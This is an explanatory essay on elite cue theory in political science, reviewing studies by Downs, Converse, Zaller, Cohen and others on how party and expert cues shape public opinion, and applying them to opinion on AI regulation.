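# Elite cues and public opinion on AI

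## What elite cue theory says and what it predicts about AI

Elite cue theory, developed mostly by American political scientists, holds that most people form opinions on complicated policies they have never studied by adopting the positions of politicians, parties, experts and other figures they trust. When those figures agree, the public tends to drift toward their view, but when they disagree, people tend to side with the camp they already belong to.

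AI looks like the kind of issue the theory is about. Very few voters could judge for themselves whether a new AI model is dangerous or what a licensing rule would do, yet most answer when pollsters ask them about AI regulation. The question of where such answers come from long predates AI.

### Opinions without information

Elite cue theory starts from an argument the economist Anthony Downs made in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). Reading up on a policy takes time, and a rational person does it only if the expected return is worth more than that time. For a voter, the return is the gain from having the better party in office, multiplied by the probability that one vote decides the election. If the right result is worth $10,000 to someone with a one-in-ten-million chance of casting the deciding vote, the expected return on voting correctly is a tenth of a cent,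 too little to justify reading a single article. Downs concluded that ignorance of politics is "a highly rational response" to life in a large democracy.

Even a voter who thinks bad AI policy could end in catastrophe has almost no private reason to study AI policy before voting, because a single vote is so unlikely to decide the election.

Downs made exceptions for people who enjoy politics, expect a very close race, or want to lobby or sway others. Everyone else relies on what he called "free" information, such as small talk or the car radio, and on shortcuts. A party's ideology is one shortcut, since a voter can treat it as a sample of all the party's positions. He also argued that people with the money and time to inform uncertain voters will supply the facts that help their own cause, and so influence many more votes than they cast.

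This ignorance seems to make survey answers unstable. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, used a panel survey to question the same American voters repeatedly over four years. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had answered at random. Converse estimated from congressional voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would have done so. Ordinary voters' party loyalty was far steadier than their view on any issue he measured, which is odd if parties exist to carry out the policies their voters want.

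People's answers in the second interview predicted their answers in the third no better than their answers in the first did. If they had been slowly changing their minds, the second interview should have been the better predictor. Converse argued that the best explanation was a hard core of people who never changed their answers, plus a remainder whose answers were close to random. This model fit the data almost perfectly on one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electric power. It fit somewhat less well on the others, where he guessed that a small group had really changed their minds. If the remainder choose between two sides at random, 13 in 20 people can give matching answers when only 6 have a firm opinion, because half of the other 14 will choose the same side twice by chance.

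Converse checked whether badly worded questions explained the unstable answers by looking at people who had brought up a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews. Their answers on that topic were much more stable, approaching the stability of party loyalty, so the questions worked for people who cared about it. He called such a group an issue public. None of the eight he mapped included a clear majority of the electorate, and they had largely different members.

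In Converse's account of how opinions spread, a small elite combines ideas into what he called "packages," and everyone else learns which ideas go together, often without learning why. Most Americans of the time had learned that Communists were atheists, but he doubted that more than a quarter would even try to explain the connection. In the same way, someone could learn that their side supports or opposes AI regulation.

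### Elites, cues and salience

In this literature, an elite is a person or body with unusual reach or authority over what others hear on an issue. Examples include party leaders, scientists, company heads, clerics and commentators. The term does not imply merit. A cue is a signal of where a known source stands, which people can use instead of studying the issue.

A party cue comes from a political party or its leaders. An out-party cue comes from the party a person opposes, and it may push that person the other way. An expert cue comes from scientists or other specialists, including the heads of AI companies when they speak as authorities on the technology. Because of expert cues, elites can influence public opinion on AI even when the parties say little. If a poll finds that voters worry about AI while both parties' leaders have said little, voters may have reached that view on their own,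 or they may equally be repeating what they heard from scientists and chief executives.

Party cues and expert cues also seem to work under different conditions. In *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, Guisinger and Saunders (2016) ran nine survey experiments on international issues, from the rise of China to climate change. Each experiment attributed a widely held expert view to an expert with no party, a Republican expert or a Democratic expert. On issues where many people did not yet share the expert view and the parties' supporters differed little, every version moved opinion, even when the expert came from the opposing party. On issues that already divided the parties' supporters, people resisted the unaffiliated expert, and only messages with a party label had an effect. If that pattern carries over to AI, scientists' warnings will influence the widest range of people before the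 parties take sides.

Salience is how important an issue is to people compared with other issues. It is separate from opinion, so a voter can tell a pollster that AI is frightening and then vote entirely on food prices. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI has low salience and that politicizing it reduces its potential to mobilize people. Low salience ought to make opinions easier for elites to change, since people care less about them, but it also makes those opinions less useful to anyone who wants a law passed.

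### The elite-led and bottom-up accounts

Elite cue theory holds that public opinion on an issue forms mainly in response to cues from elites. Its best-known statement, *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (Zaller 1992), traces people's opinions to the messages they receive and their readiness to accept them.

*Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (Hochschild 2012) uses smoking as an example of Americans following a good lead from elites. Consumption peaked at 4,345 cigarettes per adult in 1963, the Surgeon General issued a first warning report in 1964, and by 2006 consumption had fallen to just under 1,700. Between 1960 and 1990, the share of Americans who linked smoking to cancer rose from about half to nearly all. People also follow bad leads. Support for invading Iraq jumped just after Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the government's evidence of Iraqi weapons in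 February 2003, but by that November over half of Americans thought the president had lied or hidden important facts.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) compares two surveys about the federal budget deficit. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call it a very important problem in 2007, when a Republican president was running a deficit, but Republicans were more likely to do so in 2011, when a Democratic president was running one. Stable values can't easily explain both results.

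On the bottom-up account, people form opinions mainly from their own values, experience and social circles, and elites react to those opinions. Defenders of this view grant that people know little about policy but argue that they still have predispositions, meaning stable values, identities or experiences that make them more or less ready to accept a message.

Kertzer and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy*, begin from a case that the elite-led account handles badly. During the Gaza war of July 2014 leaders of both American parties backed Israel, and the Senate unanimously passed a resolution blaming Hamas. Voters split anyway. In a Gallup poll 65% of Republicans called Israel's actions justified, against 31% of Democrats. (A defender of elite cues could reply that Democrats were listening to other elites, such as journalists or clergy. The case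 counts against party leaders' control more than against elite influence in general.)

The two researchers then ran five experiments on about 4,500 American adults. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?*, which Kertzer co-wrote, explains that each participant read a made-up news article about a foreign policy debate. The researchers randomly varied which party's politicians supported the policy and what other survey participants supposedly thought of it. Other participants' views consistently shifted people's answers. The effects of party elites' views varied greatly by issue and by person, and Trump voters and people with little trust in government cared less about those views. Participants' existing general attitudes toward the use of force and America's role in the world mattered more than either influence. These results strongly support the bottom-up side, but they concern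 foreign policy and the effect of reading one article once. Outside an experiment, people's peers have usually been listening to elites too.

Few researchers would defend either account in pure form. Tappin and Mckay (2026) write in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* that the influence of party cues varies "dramatically from context to context." It is therefore useful to ask where AI falls between the two accounts.

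Whether opinion on AI follows elites affects whom people who want AI risk taken seriously should try to persuade. If it does, persuading a few party leaders, scientists and commentators may move millions of people, and one hostile president may move millions back. If it does not, public concern can survive unfriendly leaders, and politicians have to reckon with it. The forum post *Should AI safety be a mass movement?* leans toward persuading policymakers and experts, partly because a mass campaign might split the public into camps for and against safety. Whether that risk is realistic depends heavily on how cues work. Even if elites can change opinion on AI, the people they persuade may not act on their new views. Zaller reports work by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz, who found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions but give them little weight when they vote.

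### Predictions that separate the accounts

The two accounts lead to different expectations about what should happen on AI.

| What to look at | If opinion is elite-led | If opinion is bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
| Which moves first | Elites take a position, then polls shift | Polls shift while elites are silent or disagree, then politicians adjust |
| The partisan gap (the difference between two parties' supporters) after leaders take sides | It opens or widens, in the direction the leaders took | It changes little, or it was there before the leaders spoke |
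| The most attentive partisans | They differ most, because they hear the cues | They differ about as much as everyone else, or differences follow experience, such as a threatened job |
| A leader who contradicts supporters' earlier view | Most supporters who hear of it change their view | Most keep their view, and some think less of the leader |

The evidence for each row has complications. On the partisan gap, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* which found that North Americans' beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to line up with existing political divides. A gap on AI policy could grow out of those beliefs with little influence from leaders, so the relevant evidence is how the gap changes after leaders speak.

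The row on attentive partisans rests on the idea that people can't follow a cue they never heard. The gap between parties should therefore widen with political awareness, the amount of political information a person takes in and understands. In 2008 survey data on issues from taxes to abortion, Zaller found the largest party differences among the best-informed voters, who are also the best equipped to argue back. But he conceded that well-informed people may instead reason more carefully from different values and so end up further apart without elite cues.

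A leader who reverses position provides the clearest test, because supporters' loyalty now conflicts with their earlier opinion. Converse reasoned that once supporters can no longer deny that their party has switched, either the opinion or the attachment to the party must give way, and whichever does was the less central. When the American parties took opposing positions on abortion, well-informed partisans who cared little about the issue tended to adopt their party's position. Among those who cared a great deal, some changed their view and others changed party. Whether voters follow a leader who reverses position on AI should therefore depend on how much they care about it, since those who barely care have little reason to break with the leader.

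### Why agreement between elites and the public proves little

Suppose that 70% of a party's voters want stricter rules on AI and that the party's leaders want them too. The leaders may have persuaded the voters, or they may have read the polls and adopted the voters' position. Downs, whose argument about the time and effort it takes to become informed helped launch the elite-led account, centered his theory on the second possibility. He wrote that parties formulate policy strictly as a means of gaining votes. Zaller came to accept much of this point. In 2012 he wrote that party cues are "endogenous," meaning that politicians consider what the public is likely to want when choosing them, and that cues are therefore a weaker force than his book had claimed.

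Whether leaders or the public took a position first does not always show who influenced whom, as Vietnam illustrates. President Kennedy told a friendly journalist in 1963 that the United States had no prayer of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not give up territory to the Communists and then get re-elected. Polls at the time showed no such deep commitment among voters. Kennedy was responding to what political scientists call latent opinion, the opinion he expected voters to hold at the next election, after his opponents had attacked him. His successor, Lyndon Johnson, had the same worry, and in 1964 he secured a resolution authorizing force that passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2. A researcher with only speeches and polls would see leaders agree and the public then go along, and would conclude that the leaders had shaped opinion, when they had acted out of fear of the voters.

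Elites and the public can also agree without either influencing the other. Converse described the general problem as a spurious correlation, where two things move together because both depend on an earlier third factor. For example, a wave of layoffs or a frightening new AI model could alarm a senator and their constituents in the same week.

Researchers therefore look for situations in which some people heard a cue and otherwise similar people did not. Zaller's best example is again Vietnam. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war, while highly informed liberals turned against it. Exposure to cues explains this split more easily than events or values do, because both groups were living through the same war and shared a broad outlook. The pro-war message was loud enough to reach both groups, but the new antiwar message was reaching only the people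 who followed politics closely. Survey experiments create a similar difference in exposure by choosing at random who sees a cue. That settles the direction of influence inside the experiment, but in ordinary life people choose their sources and hear the other side as well.

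## How a cue changes a person's opinion

Most research on elite cues builds on the receive-accept-sample model from Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. In this model, a voter may or may not receive a politician's message. If they do, they accept or reject it. When a pollster later asks for their opinion, they answer from a quick sample of what they have accepted over the years.

In this model, people accept or reject considerations, which Zaller defines in the chapter *How citizens acquire information and convert it into public opinion* (1992) as any reasons that might lead someone to decide an issue one way or the other. "AI could take my job" is a consideration, and so is "my senator thinks this bill is dangerous." Zaller wanted a model simple enough to test on ordinary survey data, and he didn't claim that it was a fully accurate account of how people think.

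### From message to survey answer

The political scientist Asya Magazinnik quotes the model's four axioms in full in *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, an MIT lecture. The reception axiom is that the more someone engages with an issue, the more likely they are to come across and understand messages about it.

According to Zaller's resistance axiom, people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their predispositions, but only if they know enough to notice the conflict. For example, a conservative who dislikes business regulation may well agree that AI companies should pay for accidents their products cause, because it sounds fair. If she also hears that liberal Democrats wrote the proposal and that business groups are fighting it, she has a reason to reject it. Zaller called this extra information a cueing message. In his model, cues mostly help people recognize which arguments to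 reject, and people who miss the cue generally accept whatever argument reaches them.

The accessibility axiom is that the more recently someone has thought about a consideration, the faster it comes to mind. The response axiom is that people answer survey questions by averaging over the considerations that come to mind at that moment. Zaller gives the example of a man who wants government services but hates paying for them. Around April 15, when federal income tax is due, he tells a pollster that services should be cut. A few months later, just after a news report about teacher layoffs, he may take the opposite position.

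This gives a different explanation for the unstable answers that Converse found. Converse thought they came mostly from people with no real opinion, but Zaller thought many of these people had several conflicting opinions. Zaller and Feldman (1992) concluded that most survey answers reflect the thoughts that are easiest to recall at the time rather than "true attitudes."

In the sampling step, if someone holds L considerations on the liberal side of an issue and C on the conservative side, all equally easy to recall, the chance of a liberal answer is L / (L + C). A voter with three reasons to regulate AI and one reason not to will support regulation in 75% of interviews. If this voter accepts two more reasons against it, the figure falls to 50%. In *Basic processes of "attitude change"* (1992), another chapter of the book, Zaller uses "attitude change" to mean only a shift of this kind, not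 a conversion. When support for an AI bill falls by five points after a president attacks it, 5% of the public may have switched sides for good, or a much larger group may have become slightly less likely to say yes.

### Who moves most

Enns (2007), in *The Uniform Nature of Mass Opinion*, gives the model's core formula as:

Pr(change) = Pr(reception) × Pr(acceptance | reception)

The vertical bar means "given," so the last term is the chance that a person accepts a message once it has reached them. When a message conflicts with a person's predispositions, greater awareness raises the chance that it reaches them but lowers the chance that they accept it, because they are more likely to recognize that it comes from a side they oppose.

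Suppose one party's politicians argue for a new AI licensing law, and consider only the other party's supporters. The numbers below are invented.

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it | Chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |

Voters with moderate political awareness change their opinions most. They follow the news enough to hear an argument, but not closely enough to recognize that it conflicts with their political leanings. The least aware voters would be easy to persuade, but most of them never hear the argument.

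This result depends on how many people hear the message. If the party runs a campaign big enough that the three groups' chances of hearing it are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, and their chances of accepting it stay the same, the chances of change become 0.64, 0.54 and 0.19, so the least aware group is now the most likely to change its opinion. A dispute over how much computing power should trigger a safety test will probably reach few people, while a president's slogan about AI, repeated for months, could reach nearly everyone.

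### When elites agree and when they split

When nobody has a partisan reason to resist a message, people differ only in how likely they are to receive it. If all three groups accept the message with a probability of 0.8, their chances of changing their opinion are 0.16, 0.40 and 0.72. Support then rises with awareness in both parties, and the best-informed Democrats and Republicans end up with similar levels of support. In *Public Opinion*, another MIT lecture, Caughey (2013) calls this the mainstream effect.

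*The mainstream and polarization effects* (Zaller, 1992) describes how opinion changed after President Nixon's surprise announcement of wage and price controls in the summer of 1971. The controls broke with his administration's earlier policy, but commentators of all political leanings praised them. Researchers at Columbia University happened to be surveying political activists at the time. Support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost overnight, while most Democratic activists already favored them. Among the general public, support rose by only about 10 points over the following weeks. This difference fits the idea that attentive people change their opinions most when elites agree. But Republican activists were presumably also more loyal to Nixon than ordinary voters, so awareness may not explain all of it.

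If elites split by party, each voter faces two opposing messages. Zaller (1991) extended the model to this case in *Information, Values, and Opinion*. Using the same invented numbers, suppose both messages are equally loud, and everyone accepts their own side's message with a probability of 0.8 and the other side's at the rates in the table. The chance of taking in the party's own message, minus the chance of taking in the opposing one, is 0 for people with low awareness (0.16 − 0.16), 0.10 for the middle group (0.40 − 0.30) and 0.54 for the highly aware (0.72 − 0.18). The least aware are pulled equally in both directions and don't move, while the most aware follow their party. The partisan gap therefore grows with awareness, which Caughey calls the polarization effect. His lecture uses the Vietnam War to illustrate the change from one pattern to the other. In 1964, support for the war rose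 with awareness among both hawks and doves, but by 1970 the aware members of the two groups had moved far apart.

A poll on AI could check for both patterns by asking, for example, whether the government should require safety tests for powerful AI models, and by including a short quiz on political knowledge. A quiz on AI wouldn't work, because people who know a lot about AI may base their opinions on their work with it rather than on elite cues. If elites agree that the government should require the tests, support will rise with quiz scores among both Democrats and Republicans, and will be similar in the two parties at every score. If elites have split by party, Democrats and Republicans with low scores will have similar levels of support, and the gap between the parties will widen as scores rise. If elites have barely discussed the question, support should vary little with quiz scores in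 either party, and many people should say they have no opinion.

Experts who disagree without taking a party's side should make some aware people ambivalent. In Zaller's model, an aware person with no predisposition that bears on the issue accepts both sides' messages. If one famous AI researcher warns of catastrophe and another calls the fear absurd, people who follow the news closely may give less stable answers about AI than Zaller found on older issues.

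### Why people accept cues

Zaller's model describes when people accept a message but has little on why they trust the source. One explanation is that following a cue is a sensible shortcut, an idea most associated with the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Samuel Popkin. Enns cites both for the finding that cues allow people to make seemingly informed decisions without full information. Lupia's best-known study examined California's 1988 vote on five competing car insurance measures. Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. On this view, voters may even benefit when the parties move apart. Levendusky argues that polarization among elected officials makes the public's attitudes more consistent, presumably because the cues become clearer.

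How well a shortcut works depends on how closely the source's interests match the voter's. The California voters could use the industry's position because they knew what the industry wanted. A call for regulation from the head of an AI company is harder to interpret, because that person knows the technology well but could also profit from rules that burden smaller competitors.

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen and the legal scholar Dan Kahan put more weight on loyalty to a group. Kahan's version, like Downs's argument, starts from how little one person's opinion affects policy. Someone who is wrong about AI licensing suffers practically no harm from the mistake, but someone who disagrees with everyone at church or at work may lose friends. It is therefore rational for a person to believe whatever the group believes, and clever people are good at finding reasons to do so. *Motivated Skepticism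 in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (Taber and Lodge, 2006) proposes a similar bias in how people handle arguments and tests it in two experiments on issues such as affirmative action.

Kahan's account predicts that the most capable reasoners will be the most divided. Zaller's predicts much the same for the most politically aware people, because they hear more cues. A partisan gap that widens with knowledge fits both accounts, so it can't show which is right.

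A cue can also change what people think a policy is. Most people who hear of an "AI safety bill" know nothing about its contents. They might picture rules on what chatbots may say if a Democrat sponsors it, and protection for children if a Republican does. They apply the same values in each case, but to a different imagined bill. Cohen found in 2003 experiments on welfare policy that party labels could outweigh a policy's content, and thought that this change in what people imagine was part of the reason.

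These explanations differ in what should weaken a cue. If people are guessing at a bill's contents, a clear description should remove most of the cue's effect. If they are saving effort, the effect should shrink when they have good information and a reason to use it. If they are being loyal, neither will reduce the effect much, and better information may just give them more material for their arguments.

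*Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023) tested whether the speaker affects how a speech about immigration changes beliefs. Participants listened to speeches for and against immigrants by both Barack Obama and Donald Trump, and the experiment compared their effects with those of identical speeches recorded by an actor. In some conditions, the presidents influenced beliefs beyond the content of their speeches. This suggests that leaders don't persuade only through their arguments, but the result is consistent with both trust in a knowledgeable source and loyalty to a leader.

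### Cues from the other side

An endorsement can also reduce support for a policy. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, tested this during the 2008 presidential election with questions on immigration reform and housing foreclosures. Barack Obama and John McCain had taken the same position on each policy, so the experiment could truthfully attribute that position to either one (Nicholson 2014, in a summary for the American Journal of Political Science). A random third of participants read only the policy description. The others also learned that Obama supported the policy, or that McCain did.

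Democrats became more likely to oppose a policy when they learned that McCain supported it, as did Republicans when they learned that Obama supported it. An endorsement from their own party's candidate did not raise support in either group.

Zaller's resistance axiom partly explains this, since people can tell from the opponent's name that they should resist. But in Zaller's original model, people turn against a policy largely because they also hear arguments from their own side, and Nicholson's participants heard none. Caughey describes a revision by the political scientist Adam Berinsky that fits better, in which people can work out the "correct" position for them from the source alone. A Democrat who knew only that George W. Bush wanted the Iraq War could infer that Democrats should oppose it, even while leading Democrats said little against it.

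The shortcut account has trouble explaining this asymmetry, because an ally's endorsement should be at least as useful as an opponent's. Dislike of the other party explains it more easily. A more mundane explanation is that many participants already knew their own candidate's position, so reading it again changed nothing. The experiment also covered only two policies, at the height of a presidential campaign, when hostility between the parties was probably unusually strong. If the result applies to AI, a politician's endorsement of a safety bill could lose the bill votes among the politician's opponents without winning any among supporters. Advocates who want to keep the support of both parties would then have reason to prefer sponsors whom neither party's voters dislike.

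### Objections to Zaller's model

Many critics complain that Zaller's citizens hardly think. Cindy Kam argued that people can actively process what they hear. Experiments on persuasion support her, since engaged people argue against messages they dislike. Druckman (2001) reviewed research on framing effects, in which the way elites describe an issue changes people's preferences. He found isolated cases of incompetence but concluded that people generally use elites' frames competently and with sound reasoning.

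Zaller replied that people can think for themselves about politics but seldom do. His best evidence is that people's opinions on unrelated issues tend to go together. Among the best-informed quarter of American voters in 2008, 84% of those who wanted higher taxes on the rich also wanted few or no limits on abortion, compared with 27% of those who did not want higher taxes. So many people probably did not reason their way from tax policy to abortion. People may still think independently about a single issue they care about, as many who worry about AI do care about it.

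The Iraq War is a harder case for Zaller. In the fall of 2002, some highly informed Republicans opposed military action, although a Republican president and nearly all Republicans in Congress supported it. Stanley Feldman, Leonie Huddy and George Marcus attributed this opposition to newspaper reporting that cast doubt on the government's evidence about Iraqi weapons. Zaller found this plausible and suggested that news might count as a third stream of messages alongside the two parties'. But he doubted that it had much influence, partly because most Republicans kept supporting the war after the government's main justification for it proved false. News may have more influence on opinion about AI, since readers can compare at least some reports about chatbots with their own experience of using them.

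Talk among friends and colleagues barely features in the model. Zaller's book treats most political conversation as people passing on, or reacting to, what they got from the news media. But a friend who passes on a politician's argument may leave out the politician's name, and by the resistance axiom an argument without a label is easier to accept. Friends could therefore persuade people who would have rejected the same argument from its original source. The model also doesn't easily explain the finding in Kertzer and Zeitzoff's experiments that simply learning what other participants thought shifted people's answers.

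Enns objects that people who receive different numbers of messages can still receive the same balance of them. Suppose there are 20 liberal messages about an issue and 10 conservative ones. A person who receives a tenth of them gets two liberal messages and one conservative one, and a person who receives nine-tenths gets 18 and nine. Both hear twice as much from the liberal side. If opinions depend on the balance of messages, the two people's opinions should move together, even though one hears nine times as much. Enns compared views on the Vietnam War and defense spending among Americans with different levels of education and information, and found that the most and least informed changed their views at the same time and in the same direction.

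Parallel opinion trends among more and less educated people are a serious problem for the claim that inattentive people miss what elites are saying. They are weaker evidence against the polarization pattern. If aware Democrats move left and aware Republicans move right, the average for all aware people may hardly change, so the two education groups can still move in parallel while Democrats and Republicans within one of them diverge.

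Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested Zaller's model on Canada's 1988 election. The campaign centered on a free trade agreement with the United States, which the governing Conservatives supported and both main opposition parties opposed. Interviewers questioned 3,609 voters over 47 days. As the model predicts, more aware voters were more likely to know where the parties stood on ties with the United States (65% of the most aware third knew, compared with 30% of the least aware third). But among voters who knew this, the more aware were no more likely to bring their view of the agreement into line with their predispositions. Those predisposed against the agreement became less supportive of it during the campaign, regardless of how aware they were.

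A decent reply is that Dobrzynska and Blais limited their second test to voters who knew where each party stood. Zaller thought people need that information to resist a message, so the limit may have removed most of the difference they were looking for. Their other criticism is harder to answer. The model's predictions depend on how loud and how familiar a message is, and a researcher can choose those values after seeing the results. Zaller conceded that a model able to explain many patterns "may actually explain very little of substance." Anyone applying the model to AI should therefore decide how loud each side's message is before looking at the polls.

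Some of the apparent ignorance may come from bad measurement. Paul Goren found that after correcting for random error in survey answers, poorly informed people connected their values to policies about as well as the best informed did. If so, they may be harder for elites to sway than Zaller thought. Zaller objected that the correction also removes real ambivalence, which is part of what his model is meant to explain. When he reanalyzed two of Goren's tests with the same correction for everyone, the link between values and policy opinions was about 60% stronger in the best-informed third than in the worst-informed third. He also pointed out that when a question about President Bush's 2002 tax cuts let people say they had no opinion, 53% of the poorly informed did so, against 24% of the highly informed.

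The sampling step also has an alternative. On some subjects, people may keep a running tally, updating an overall impression as they hear things and then forgetting the details. Lodge, Steenbergen and Brau (1995), in *The Responsive Voter*, applied this idea to how voters judge candidates. Caughey suggests that people keep such tallies for prominent figures such as presidents but construct their answers on most issues on the spot. Someone could then have a firm opinion of Trump or of a well-known AI executive but only a loose collection of thoughts about AI policy, which would make their policy opinion much easier to change.

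In his 1992 book, Zaller gave experts a large role in originating cues, by working out good policies and passing them to politicians. He later rejected this account, and by 2012 he thought that activists and interest groups usually mattered more. On abortion, feminists fought their way into the Democratic Party and religious conservatives into the Republican Party, often against the wishes of established members. Each party's leaders then began sending the cues that ordinary supporters followed. If the same happens with AI, the cues that voters hear from their party will depend more on which groups gain influence over the party's nominations than on what most AI researchers believe.

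## How strong cue effects are and what limits them

Researchers have measured the effect of cues in dozens of experiments, perhaps hundreds, and found anything from almost no effect to a complete reversal of opinion. The most famous result is near the top of that range, so anyone who treats it as typical will overestimate how much party leaders can change opinion.

### Cohen's welfare experiments

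In *Party Over Policy*, Cohen (2003) had American college students read a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real program, paying a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years, plus full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The other was harsher than any real program, with $250 a month, partial insurance and a lifetime limit of a year and a half. Half of the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse.

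Students rated the plans according to which party supported them. On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor), liberal students gave an average of 5.5 to plans that Democrats supported and 3.2 to plans they opposed. Conservative students gave 5.5 to plans with Republican support and 2.7 to plans without it. Whether the plan was lavish or harsh had no detectable effect of its own on either group's ratings.

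The students could tell the plans apart. In a second experiment with 54 liberals, those who saw no party label rated the generous plan 4.8 and the harsh one 3.3. Those told that Democrats supported the harsh plan and Republicans the generous one rated the harsh plan 5.0 and the generous one 3.2. Students who rated themselves as knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as much as the others did.

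Carelessness doesn't explain this either. Conservatives in a third experiment said they read just as closely with party labels as without them, and they remembered about as many details. When Cohen asked students what had shaped their opinions, they gave the most credit to the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government, and the least to the views of Democrats and Republicans. So pollsters can't learn how much people follow cues by asking them.

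Several features of the design probably made the effect unusually large. Cohen chose students with strong party loyalties and strong feelings about welfare, and the first experiment had only 79 of them. Both parties were almost unanimous, and the report quoted politicians, so students got arguments along with the party labels. When Cohen left out the quotations in a further test on 29 liberals, learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan lowered its rating from 5.2 to 4.1. The drop in the earlier experiment was larger, from 4.8 to 3.2, but with so few students the difference may be due to chance.

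Cohen was surprised that students in both camps liked a plan better when its supporters seemed to be departing from their usual position. When Republicans supported the plan, students rated the generous version 4.9 on average and the harsh version 3.7. If the same is true of AI, a politician known for opposing business regulation might persuade more people to support AI rules than one who always favors regulation.

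### The size of a typical effect

Larger and more varied samples give much smaller effects. For *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt asked American adults in January 2021 about five policies, from auditing the Federal Reserve to single-payer health care. For each policy, they randomly chose which participants saw the positions of Donald Trump and Barack Obama, who disagreed on all five. Seeing these positions moved participants about half a point toward their own side's leader on a seven-point scale.

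*Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison 2021) found almost exactly the same average in three experiments on about 5,000 Democrats and Republicans. To make these results comparable, the table gives each one as a share of the answer scale's full range. Each row compares people who saw a cue with people who saw none.

| Experiment | Participants | Cue | Shift toward the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
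| Cohen, third experiment | 28 conservative students | Republicans support a generous welfare plan, Democrats a harsh one | 33% of the scale |
| Cohen, second experiment | 54 liberal students | Democrats support a harsh welfare plan | 28% |
| Cohen, test without quotations | 29 liberal students | Democrats oppose a generous welfare plan | 19% |
| Tappin and Hewitt | 773 adults | Trump's and Obama's positions on five policies | about 8% |
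| Robison, three experiments | about 5,000 partisans | Own party supports a change to taxes or air traffic control | 8% |

Most people who move half a point stay on the same side of the question, so a shift of 8% of the scale doesn't mean that 8% of people changed sides. But if the public is evenly divided, a shift of that size can decide which side has a majority.

Even 8% may be too high for a policy picked at random, because Tappin and Hewitt chose issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate effects. For a 2023 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, Tappin reanalyzed older data and ran a new experiment on 34 American policy issues to measure how much cue effects vary by issue. He estimated that this variation alone is between a third and two-thirds as large as the variation among published studies. Much of the disagreement in this literature may therefore come from researchers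 asking about different policies. An experiment on one AI bill also reveals little about how strong cues would be on another.

### Real politicians and real reversals

In a survey experiment, everyone reads the cue, usually with nothing competing for their attention. Other researchers have studied what happens when actual politicians take positions.

Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) used panel surveys to test whether people choose a politician first or a policy first. During the 2000 presidential campaign, George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security contributions in the stock market, and Al Gore opposed the idea. Lenz found little sign that voters who liked the proposal moved toward Bush as the campaign drew attention to it, as they should have if voters choose candidates by policy. Instead, voters who learned where the candidates stood tended to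 adopt the position of the candidate they already preferred. He found the same pattern on other issues and in other countries. Voters were not randomly assigned to learn the candidates' positions, so those who learned them may have differed from other voters in ways the surveys did not measure.

David Broockman and Daniel Butler ran two field experiments, published in 2017, in which American state legislators sent letters to their constituents and the researchers randomly varied what the letters said. Voters whose legislator took a position in the letter often adopted it, even when the legislator gave hardly any reasons. Voters who had previously disagreed with the position didn't think less of the legislator. This is strong evidence that politicians can lead voters without much harm to their own standing, at least on state-level questions that most people have barely considered. A national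 leader who reverses position on a well-known issue takes a bigger risk.

Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard (2021) were running a five-wave panel survey in Denmark when parties suddenly changed their positions on two major welfare issues, unemployment benefits and early retirement. Supporters of those parties changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position contradicted their earlier views. Parties also give arguments when they change position, so the party label alone may not have persuaded people. Still, this is probably the best single study supporting the elite-led account, because the issues were familiar, the benefits mattered to people's lives, and the politicians were real.

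Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, report a similar result from Finland, where voters' preferences shifted in response to two welfare reforms that their own parties had initiated. They ask why citizens, who typically like welfare programs, often barely punish the parties that cut them. If supporters come to agree with the cuts, that would mostly explain it. Voters therefore follow their party's lead even in Denmark and Finland, which both have many parties and less hostility between them than the United States.

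### What Trump's endorsement is worth

Party loyalty is hard to distinguish from agreement with the party's ideas because the two usually lead to the same opinion. A Republican who supports a tax cut after hearing that Republican leaders want it may simply like tax cuts. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2019) addressed this problem by using Trump's positions. He had publicly taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues, so they could truthfully attribute either one to him. For example, some participants read that Trump supported raising the minimum wage, others read that he opposed it, and others read nothing about him.

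Many Republicans followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to do so. The result for self-described conservatives is the most surprising, since committed conservatives should be the first to object to a liberal policy. Barber and Pope concluded that for many Americans, "conservative" is closer to a team name than to a set of policy beliefs. Their finding on knowledge differs from Cohen's, but Cohen's students were all educated and politically committed, so he had much less chance of finding a difference by level of knowledge.

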